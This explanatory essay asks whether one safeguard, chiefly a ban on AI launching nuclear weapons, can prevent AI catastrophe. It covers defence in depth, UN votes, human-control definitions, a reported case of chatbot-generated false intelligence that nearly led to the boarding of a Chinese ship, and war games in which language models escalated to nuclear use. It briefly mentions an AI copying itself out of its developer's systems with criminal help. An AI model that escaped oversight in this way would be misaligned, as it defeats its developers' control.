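# Can one safeguard prevent an AI catastrophe, or are many needed together?

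## What would it mean for one safeguard to be enough?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) contributes to harm on the scale of millions of deaths, or to a permanent loss of human control. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed many ways to reduce it. Some are one clear rule, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons or a halt to building AI far more capable than people. Others combine many tests, controls and laws, on the view that any one of them will sometimes fail or will miss some dangers. Whether a single rule could be enough depends on how the harm would come about and on what "enough" means, which people who argue about it seldom define.

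The threshold of millions of deaths is a convention, though a common one. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used a threshold of only 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses for a project on AI failures. A lower threshold includes more kinds of event, so one safeguard is less likely to prevent them all.

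### Sources, routes and safeguards

Writers usually trace catastrophic AI risk to some version of four sources. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance to create a deadly pathogen. In an accident, an AI system causes harm that nobody intended, perhaps because it was unreliable or its operators were careless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In slow social change, people gradually hand decisions over to AI, with no single disaster along the way, until they can no longer take the decisions back.

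Other lists divide the risks differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), for example, treats military and corporate races as a separate source of risk. The categories can also overlap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that pursues aims its developer never intended and recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers.

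Explaining how a source of risk could lead to harm requires a route, which is a chain of events from the use or behaviour of AI to a catastrophe. Chin writes routes out step by step. A short one starts with a model that can help make biological weapons, continues with the release of a pathogen and ends in mass death. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a longer one, in which a dangerous process affects the real world, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, and then people fail to recover. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, since proof that AI can cause serious disruption is not proof that the disruption would become permanent. Reliably blocking an essential step closes that route, but it doesn't establish how large the total risk is, because other routes may bypass the blocked step.

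A safeguard is any technical, organisational or legal measure meant to make such a harm less likely or less severe. Safeguards act at different points on the route to harm. Some act on the building of a system, as when a developer declines to create a dangerous capability or a government forbids it. Some act on the system's behaviour, such as training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Others act on its use, such as restricting a powerful model to customers the developer has vetted. Safeguards can also act on the people a system informs. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), want nuclear powers to separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a human has to carry the output of the first to the second. Safeguards at the far end of the route act on the final means of harm,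 such as the missile or the power grid.

Experts disagree about which end deserves more attention. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues observe in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that measures on building and distributing AI get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to prepare for harmful uses that nobody prevented. In one of their examples, a company that expects criminals to break into its files could plant false documents among the real ones.

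Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, also favours the later steps, but for a different reason. Luuk argues that even a very intelligent system can do little without knowledge it can act on and permission to act. In Luuk's simulation of a purely digital setting, a highly capable agent finished its search for new capabilities 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the hundred possible steps required a slow authorisation, it was 2.8 times as fast. The simulation measures speed in an artificial search problem, so it supports a claim about delay but does not show how much harm the delay would prevent.

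### Several locks or several doors

People who say that one safeguard is not enough may be making either of two claims, and the remedies differ.

They may mean that the safeguard could fail at its own job. The remedy is defence in depth, which places several safeguards one behind another on the same route, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The term is standard in nuclear engineering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in depth* describes independent and redundant layers, arranged so that operators never rely exclusively on any one layer, "no matter how robust". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs from a model by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and it recommends layers to make AI systems more robust.

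Or they may mean that the safeguard, however well it works, acts on only some of the routes. The remedy is then to increase coverage, the share of routes on which at least one safeguard acts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) relies on a similar point. It treats artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) as posing several independent risks. A developer who makes such a system do what its owner wants has dealt with one of these risks, but the owner may still want to dominate the world.

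Safeguards can add depth or coverage, like locks on a house with several doors. A second lock on the front door adds depth, and a first lock on the back door adds coverage. If the back door is unlocked, a burglar can get in no matter how many locks the front door has.

A plan can easily have depth against one risk without covering others. Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defence against misalignment, their term for an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intentions. They first try to train the system to have no such aims. In case that fails, they add monitoring and access controls that treat it as an untrusted insider. This gives the plan depth against misalignment, but they set aside what they call structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault. They do so because these risks often call for new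 norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. That choice is reasonable for a company's technical plan, but the plan could work perfectly and still leave whole routes to catastrophe open.

The best-known general argument for defence in depth has a similar limit. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) distinguish three layers: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does. They conclude that a large budget should usually be divided among all three. But they only address how to divide money between layers against a given risk or set of risks, and explicitly leave open how to divide it between different risks. Their argument therefore doesn't show that every route needs its own safeguard.

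Good coverage doesn't always require many measures either. A halt to building the most dangerous systems, if it held, would act on every route that starts with such a system, giving wide coverage but no depth. Many layered controls on a single laboratory would add depth but cover only that laboratory. The number of measures is therefore a poor guide to coverage or depth.

The two questions also interact, because a safeguard can be strong against one route to catastrophe and nearly useless against another. Luuk distinguishes three routes by which a superintelligent system might quickly do catastrophic harm. In the first, the means of harm already exist behind a narrow authorisation barrier, and nearly everything depends on that barrier. In the second, the system has to invent something new in the physical world, and slow experiments give people time even if they do nothing. The third is entirely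 digital, so slow experiments offer no protection. A country that put all its effort into guarding existing weapons would address the first route well but do little about the other two.

### The launch ban

Nuclear arsenals fit Luuk's description of means of harm that already exist behind a barrier. The best-known narrow prohibition in this field is the launch ban, a rule that AI may not decide on or carry out the launch of nuclear weapons. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on the principle in late 2024. If any single safeguard could be enough, the launch ban looks like a good candidate, because it is short, nearly everyone approves of it, and it applies at the last step before an enormous harm.

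A launch ban is arguably not enough on its own. It prevents AI from ordering or carrying out a nuclear strike, but the humans who keep that power may rely on warnings, analyses and advice that AI has produced, so AI can still help bring about a nuclear war that a human orders. The ban also does nothing to stop AI from contributing to catastrophes that don't involve nuclear weapons, such as an engineered pandemic.

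The second of those sentences has serious support. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that present AI systems could amplify the blind spots of human decision-makers, speed up escalation and overload leaders with information during a crisis. AI could do all of this without violating a launch ban. The argument alone establishes that the ban leaves some risk, but not how likely this route to war is or how much of the total risk it makes up. Whether the remaining risk makes the ban insufficient depends on the standard used.

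### Three meanings of "enough"

By the strictest standard, a safeguard is enough if it removes the risk. A single measure does this only if every route to the harm passes through the point where the measure acts, and it never fails there. The launch ban clearly doesn't meet this standard for catastrophic AI risk as a whole. It would meet it for the narrower risk of an AI ordering a nuclear launch, if every nuclear power always obeyed the ban. Supporters who call the ban sufficient may have only that narrower risk in mind.

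By a second, weaker standard, a safeguard is enough if it brings the risk below an agreed level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. A safeguard that sometimes fails can still meet this standard if the risk was small to begin with or the failures are rare enough. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, proposes the same approach for AI in nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and equipment through which states monitor, plan for and direct their nuclear forces). Under this proposal, states would go beyond promising human oversight and set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch.

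There is no agreed level of acceptable risk for AI in general. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that companies defined their limits by what a model can do, without stating how much risk they would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes much the same practice two years later. It adds that safety engineers traditionally look at residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, while many AI organisations look at marginal risk, the difference in risk from some baseline, and choose different baselines. If the baseline is what rival models already offer, a new model that adds almost nothing to it has a low marginal risk, even if the danger from all the models together is high. One company's safeguard could then count as enough by the marginal measure while the risk to the world stays well above any level that people would agree to.

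Under the third standard, a safeguard is enough for now if it is the best available use of the next dollar, researcher or hour of diplomacy. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reason that the first gains on any one layer tend to be cheap and later ones more expensive, so spreading money over several layers is usually worthwhile only when the budget is fairly large. Someone with little to spend might therefore be right to put everything into one safeguard, even if much risk would remain.

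Much of the dispute over launch bans looks different once these standards are separated. Melissa Parke, of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, wrote that a human making the final launch decision "would not be enough" (Parke (2023)). She was asking what danger remains, and cited evidence that people are bad at supervising automated systems. Klare and Liang ask the same question. They want every nuclear power to adopt the rule of human control, but they call it a starting point and list what else is necessary. The strategist P. W. Singer also thinks that the main danger comes from human decisions, but he objects to how effort is being spent. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) dismisses efforts to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as "purely symbolic" and says research money and political attention are going to a route to war that he considers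 already closed. He would rather see limits on hypersonic missiles, which leave leaders less time to decide.

Part of the disagreement is about facts and remains after this sorting. Singer holds that no leader, elected or authoritarian, would let a machine make the most important decision of their life, with or without a rule. If he is right, the ban prevents almost nothing. If some government would be tempted, perhaps for fear of losing its leaders in a first strike, the ban closes a real route to catastrophe and is worth more than he allows. His evidence also supports both sides on the third standard. He remarks that Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would have considered delegating the decision anyway. That is a reason to expect little benefit from the ban, but equally a reason to think it imposes little burden, and a measure with a small benefit can still be worth having if the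 burden is small enough.

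## What would a ban on AI nuclear launch prohibit?

How much a launch ban prevents depends on its wording, and the wording governments have accepted so far is very short. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", a phrase that the UN General Assembly later quoted in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). That decision comes near the end of a long process, and a rule about it does not cover most of that process.

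Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, remarks in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that people often picture nuclear use as a single dramatic choice by a head of state. American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which Shanahan sets out. The last column of the table below shows how a launch ban would apply to each.

| Function | What it includes | Does a launch ban touch it? |
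|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | No |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for using nuclear weapons | No |
| Situation monitoring | Gathering and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | No |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about using nuclear weapons | The choice to launch, but not the analysis and advice before it |
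| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute or end a strike, or to destroy or disable weapons | The launch, but not the other actions |

A president with a few minutes to answer a warning still chooses from plans written earlier, based on what monitoring systems report, and the ban lets AI help produce both the plans and the reports. Read literally, the Biden-Xi sentence covers even less, because it mentions the decision but not its execution. The two presidents didn't rule out software taking over once a human had decided, though they surely didn't mean to allow it.

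Nuclear command runs on many systems, so a government could not keep AI out by excluding it from a single machine. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of these systems, and that many non-nuclear sensors and networks feed into them.

### What governments have promised

The Biden-Xi statement is a political promise. Shanahan calls it nonbinding and thinks a formal international agreement against AI launch is unlikely in the near term.

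In a 2022 UN working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made a broader promise to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Informing a decision includes much of situation monitoring, so a government that took the word "informing" seriously would have to keep people involved in early warning as well as in the launch. But the working paper never mentions AI. Shanahan also found that the US State Department had put nearly the same language into a draft of its declaration on responsible military use of AI, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

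The US Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. This statement of principle carries no penalty. American commanders see no conflict between human control and wider use of AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority.

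In a resolution on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that systems using AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The request for published policies amounts to a launch ban. The demand for oversight of whole command systems is much broader and could cover all five functions.

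The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. A United Nations press release lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six countries that have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel. China, India and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, abstained, so none of the nine nuclear powers voted in favour.

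*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani published by RSIS, a research school in Singapore, collects the governments' objections to the resolution. Russia considered a General Assembly debate premature before the nuclear states had discussed the matter among themselves. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Pakistan thought it too narrow, since AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems. None of these was an objection to human control or an argument for letting AI launch a weapon, and the text that France and the United Kingdom voted against quoted their own policy of human control. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear powers wanted to stop even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. The vote is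 therefore weak evidence about a ban limited to launch, though better evidence that nuclear states would resist anything wider.

The United States has also grown warier of international rules on military AI in general. In November 2025 it opposed a broader resolution at the committee stage, after supporting a similar one the year before. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralised control (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

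Governments talked more about AI in 2026. US President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on it, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). UN members met in Geneva in June to discuss military AI, which Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes as the first such gathering under UN auspices. At a Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs. In November, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observed that governments found AI launch easy to disavow but had still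 made no formal commitment against it.

Outsiders can read a published doctrine and count votes at the UN, but they can check very little of what governments have promised. A satellite photograph of a missile silo won't show whether an officer or a program has the authority to fire. Mennesson and Harjani point out that nuclear states have consistently refused to disclose details of their command systems. The General Assembly therefore asked them only to report voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". A government could break a launch ban by changing software inside a secret system, and other governments might learn of it only in a war.

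### The case for the ban

A promise that nobody can verify may still be worth having, and this one has a good deal in its favour.

A ban would remove the most direct route from an AI error to a nuclear war. The General Assembly's resolution lists several ways AI could go wrong in nuclear command, including malfunction, intrusion by an enemy and hallucinated outputs. If software had launch authority, any of these could fire a missile without anyone's agreement, whereas a person with that authority would first have to believe the error. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how a partly automated Soviet warning system falsely indicated an American missile attack in 1983. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.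 No one would have made that judgment if the system had been authorized to respond to its own warnings.

The ban would also change little for states that already keep humans in charge. Singer notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can authorise a launch. The ban would stop him only from delegating a power he wants to keep. Shanahan, writing in September 2025, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. That makes it easier to agree now, because no military yet has to dismantle a system it has paid for and depends on. Shanahan expects states to become more likely to automate if no agreement or norm discourages them. He adds that the mere belief that a rival is thinking of reducing human oversight could be destabilising. A public promise may calm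 that fear a little, though a suspicious government will want more than that.

It also helps that a voter or a foreign minister can understand "no AI launches nuclear weapons" without knowing how a neural network works. A limit on the probability of accidental launch might be a better safety standard, but governments would first have to agree on how to calculate that probability.

Finally, the ban can open talks when little else does. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and a conference to review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended that spring with no agreed document. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, sees more room for agreement on AI's role in nuclear weapons than on most other issues in either field. It argues that the speed at which militaries can absorb AI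 matters more to a treaty than the speed at which AI changes, which critics often say is too fast for treaties. It says militaries absorb AI slowly, so the capabilities covered by an agreement made now would change over years, not months. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise urged Trump to begin with a renewed commitment to human control and then move the discussion to working-level experts.

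Such talks could take up a US-Chinese proposal that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published in September 2026 as Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both belong to an unofficial dialogue that has met since 2019, and AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes what they want. Jiang would forbid AI to decide independently on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or important infrastructure. An autonomous program might exceed its instructions, and the country under attack would have little time to work out whether anyone had ordered the attack. Jiang also wants a military hotline so that one side can tell the other that an AI system has acted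 by accident.

The proposal starts from the Biden-Xi principle and extends to dangers that a launch ban doesn't cover, as one would hope from a first step. Its hotline is a weak point. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing crisis line because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk before the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over by then. When AsiaOne reported on the proposal, neither government had publicly endorsed it.

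### Why a state might want automation anyway

The argument that the ban costs nothing assumes that no government has a use for automated launch. There are at least three possible uses.

One pressure towards automation is speed. Some nuclear states may fire as soon as they detect incoming missiles, a posture known as launch on warning, which Shanahan notes can leave only minutes for a decision. Su and colleagues think the fear of false negatives, or attacks that the warning system misses, could drive militaries towards faster and wider automation. Fear of falling behind rivals may also push a state to automate.

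Another is guaranteed retaliation. The Soviet Union deployed a system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, to make sure it could strike back even if an American attack killed its leaders. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the system watched for signs of a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to the lower-ranking official operating it. The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand as a deterrent, because an enemy gains less from killing a president if the missiles will launch anyway.

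Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about a third use, aggression. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike on any NATO country that came to help. Such threats are normally hard to believe, because the victim could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons and because states have a long-standing norm against using them. Automation might make the threat more believable, since no leader would have to choose mutual destruction when the moment came.

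A survey experiment tested the idea on British members of parliament and members of the public, using the Estonian scenario. Respondents found the Russian threat more credible when automation would carry it out, and they were more willing to back down. In this imagined crisis, however, respondents could take the automation as given, while a real British government would have to find out whether Moscow had built such a system or was bluffing. An automated threat would be hard to prove because of the same secrecy that makes a launch ban hard to verify.

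Still, the argument exposes a gap in Singer's reasoning. He may be right that leaders want to keep this decision for themselves, but a leader could give it up to frighten an opponent. Dead Hand is evidence for both sides, since a nuclear power automated part of the path to launch, for reasons that seemed good to its planners, but left the last step to a human official.

A launch ban probably would not forbid Dead Hand. The machine detected the attack and transferred launch authority, but a person decided whether to launch, and the Biden-Xi statement promises only that a human will make that decision.

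### What counts as human control

Su and colleagues find that states broadly agree that humans must keep control of nuclear decisions, but agree much less on what this requires. States have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. These could be limited to the order to fire, or could also include choosing targets and judging whether an attack is under way. The definition matters most for situation monitoring, where AI could influence a leader's decision without making it.

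Each country also has its own idea of what "human control" means. It can mean having a human "in the loop", where a system acts only after a person approves, or "on the loop", where the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. A system that detects an attack and launches in five minutes unless an officer cancels would break a launch ban under the first definition, because no human decided to launch. A government that preferred the second could claim that the officer was in control throughout.

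Jiang asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, he warns, both countries could use identical language to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. The US-Chinese dialogue has made a start by compiling parallel American and Chinese lists of AI terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) presents them as a way for each side to know exactly what the other means. It is useful to know that two definitions differ, but the two governments would still have to agree on one.

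China and the United States define nuclear command systems differently. Su and colleagues report that in China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. The American term covers much more infrastructure, including what planners and decision-makers use. If both governments promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear command systems, the American promise would apply to a wider range of infrastructure.

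What a ban covers also depends on how it defines "artificial intelligence." Mennesson and Harjani use the term, in this setting, for systems trained on large datasets, as opposed to those that follow prewritten rules. A crude automatic launcher needs no training data and could be programmed to fire whenever certain sensors detect nuclear explosions and contact with the capital is lost. Under Mennesson and Harjani's definition, such a machine isn't AI, so a ban on AI launch would leave it legal even though no human would make the decision to launch. A rule requiring a human act before every launch would cover both kinds of machine.

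Negotiators could close most of these gaps with a longer text that requires a human's active approval for any launch, whatever technology the state uses, and lists the other actions that only a human may take. But the Biden-Xi statement was easy to accept partly because it did neither. A longer list would affect the early-warning and planning systems in which several nuclear states expect AI to be useful, which was their stated objection to the UN resolution. It would also require them to discuss in detail the command systems they have been least willing to describe.

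## How could AI help start a nuclear war without the power to launch?

A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons leaves the decision to a human, but that person still relies on outside information to judge whether an attack is under way, what the enemy intends and how long there is to respond. AI can affect all of these judgments through indirect influence, which means shaping an outcome through the information, advice or pressure that reaches human decision-makers.

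In Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, Oliver Guest guessed that AI makes a nuclear war in the next 30 years about 30% more likely, assuming nobody builds AI powerful enough to transform society. He attributed about 45% of that extra risk to AI making nuclear forces easier to destroy, 30% to states delegating launch authority, 20% to leaders having worse information and 5% to autonomous conventional weapons. By these figures, a perfect ban on giving AI launch authority would leave most of the added risk. But the figures are one researcher's impressions, based mainly on reading he did in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the share for worse information may now be too low.

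### The report about the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September, CNN reported what happened next in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four unnamed sources.

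*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how an analyst at a US special operations command produced the report. The analyst first queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made the chatbot's mistake look like ordinary intelligence work.

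The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials dug deeper into the report only just before the operation, according to the passages of CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and they called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

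Much about the incident remains unknown. CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying and did not say where it was bound, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system (Feng, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, 2026). No one has publicly explained what made the officials look again, and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. Three Democratic senators have since asked for inspectors general to investigate, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that they released no independent evidence of the incident.

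"Almost started a war" is also one person's opinion. If the boarding had gone ahead, Chinese leaders would still have had to choose a response, and American leaders would then have had to choose theirs. Analysts made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors found none on board, and China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to war.

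The incident is better evidence for the narrower claim that an AI's error can bring armed forces close to a confrontation even when the AI has no authority. A chatbot made an error, several people passed it on, and armed forces came close to boarding a ship that belonged to a nuclear power. A rule against letting AI order the boarding would have made no difference, because humans ordered the preparations. Human checking did stop the operation, which counts in favour of human control, but it did so very late, and one success doesn't show how often such checks work.

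Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a crisis simulation programme at Stanford University, found the story believable. She told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that even before AI there were bad intelligence officers who failed to ask where their data came from and didn't mention how uncertain it was. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of what it is based on.

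### Why Petrov is a hard act to follow

Keating suspects that people who want a human in the loop are imagining someone like Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed the false Soviet warning of 1983. His case is a good argument for human control, but he had advantages that the officers who read the report about the Chinese ship lacked.

He knew that the warning came from a machine. The system was new and he did not fully trust it. He also had his own reason to doubt the warning, since the screen showed only a handful of missiles and he expected a real American attack to involve far more. The officers who received the ship report did not know that its conclusion came from a chatbot. As far as they could tell, a colleague had examined the evidence and reached that conclusion, so they could not discount it as a chatbot's answer until somebody discovered its source.

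Even people who know they are dealing with a machine may not question it as Petrov did. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated systems too much and to overlook problems they have not flagged. It can lead someone to act on a false alarm, or to relax because no alarm has sounded.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this tendency in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most.

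The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the results may not carry over to trained officers. If they do, the difficult period for an army is when most of its people have started to use AI but few understand it well. The US military may be in that period now. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy in January 2026 to make it an "AI-first" force. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking the systems' output.

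Some evidence also comes from real operations. The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, which Keating cites, reported that Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected members of Hamas. They did so despite evidence that as many as one in ten of its identifications were wrong. A human was formally in the loop for each strike, but a person who approves nearly everything adds little protection.

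### Warnings that nobody can question

A missile warning is harder to check than a ship's manifest. A ship takes days to cross a sea, and officials can delay boarding it while they investigate. A leader who hears that missiles are on their way may have only minutes, and can't send anyone to look.

Suppose a state uses AI to combine signals from satellites, radar and intercepted messages into a single estimate of whether an attack is under way. An officer reports the estimate to the president, who decides whether to launch. But a modern neural network turns thousands of inputs into a number without listing reasons that the officer could examine as Petrov examined his. If an unusual reflection of sunlight or an enemy's tampering makes the number wrong, the officer may have no reason to doubt it beyond a general feeling that the machine could be mistaken.

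Even an excellent system would produce mostly false alarms if real attacks were rare enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, that the system detects 99% of real attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000. When an alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is

(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09

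or about 9%. An officer who has heard that the system catches 99% of attacks may easily take the alarm to be 99% certain. Experience won't correct the mistake, because one false alarm in 10,000 days is about one in 27 years, and many officers would never see one before the day it mattered.

Nobody can measure these rates properly for a real warning system. Singer notes that there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war, because nuclear-armed powers have never used nuclear weapons against each other. Engineers can test a system on simulated attacks, but they would have to guess what a real attack looks like.

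A third party might also cause a false alarm. Rethink Priorities describes how a state or terrorist group could use AI-assisted hacking to make a warning system show an attack that isn't happening, in the hope of starting a war between two other countries. Fear of hacking could do harm even if no hack took place. A leader who already suspected an attack might not trust a warning system that showed nothing, because the enemy could have hacked it.

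Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that some uses of AI in this area could instead add stability. In the example above, cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 9% to about 50%, and would leave far fewer alarms to misjudge. Software that sorted the evidence faster could also give a leader more time to think. Rethink Priorities mentions a journal article, co-written by NATO's director for nuclear policy, that also argues AI could strengthen nuclear stability. Guest did not find it very convincing, but he thought it might show what people in government believe.

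Better warning is worth having if people keep treating it as fallible, which gets harder as false alarms become rarer. With a tenth as many false alarms, half of all alarms would still be false, but they would come about once in 270 years, and an officer would have even less reason from experience to doubt one. AI in early warning therefore makes war less likely only if the improvement in accuracy outweighs the increase in people's deference to the system, and there is very little evidence about how much deference would increase.

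### Advice from language models

Leaders in a crisis also want to know what to do, and staff can now ask a language model. To study how such models reason about nuclear confrontation, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident or an unauthorised act.

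In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. The models reached full strategic war only three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, which the accident rule changed to full strategic war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

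The 95% figure, which became a newspaper headline, is almost useless for estimating how likely a real nuclear war is. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". Each one began in a serious crisis and ended with a winner, and some included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again. The models faced no real consequences, whether from losing or from having to govern ruined cities after a win. People did not play the same games for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the rules. The games also had no human leader who could read a model's advice and reject it.

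An earlier experiment that Payne cites did include humans. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) put language models and national security experts through a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. This result makes it harder to attribute the models' aggression entirely to the design of Payne's games, though the experiment used older models.

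Payne's most useful result for anyone who wants to use a model as an adviser is probably that GPT-5.2 went as far as tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17% of games without one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Still, a defence ministry that found a model cautious in tests without time pressure would have learned little about the advice the model would give close to a deadline.

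### The objection that humans decide

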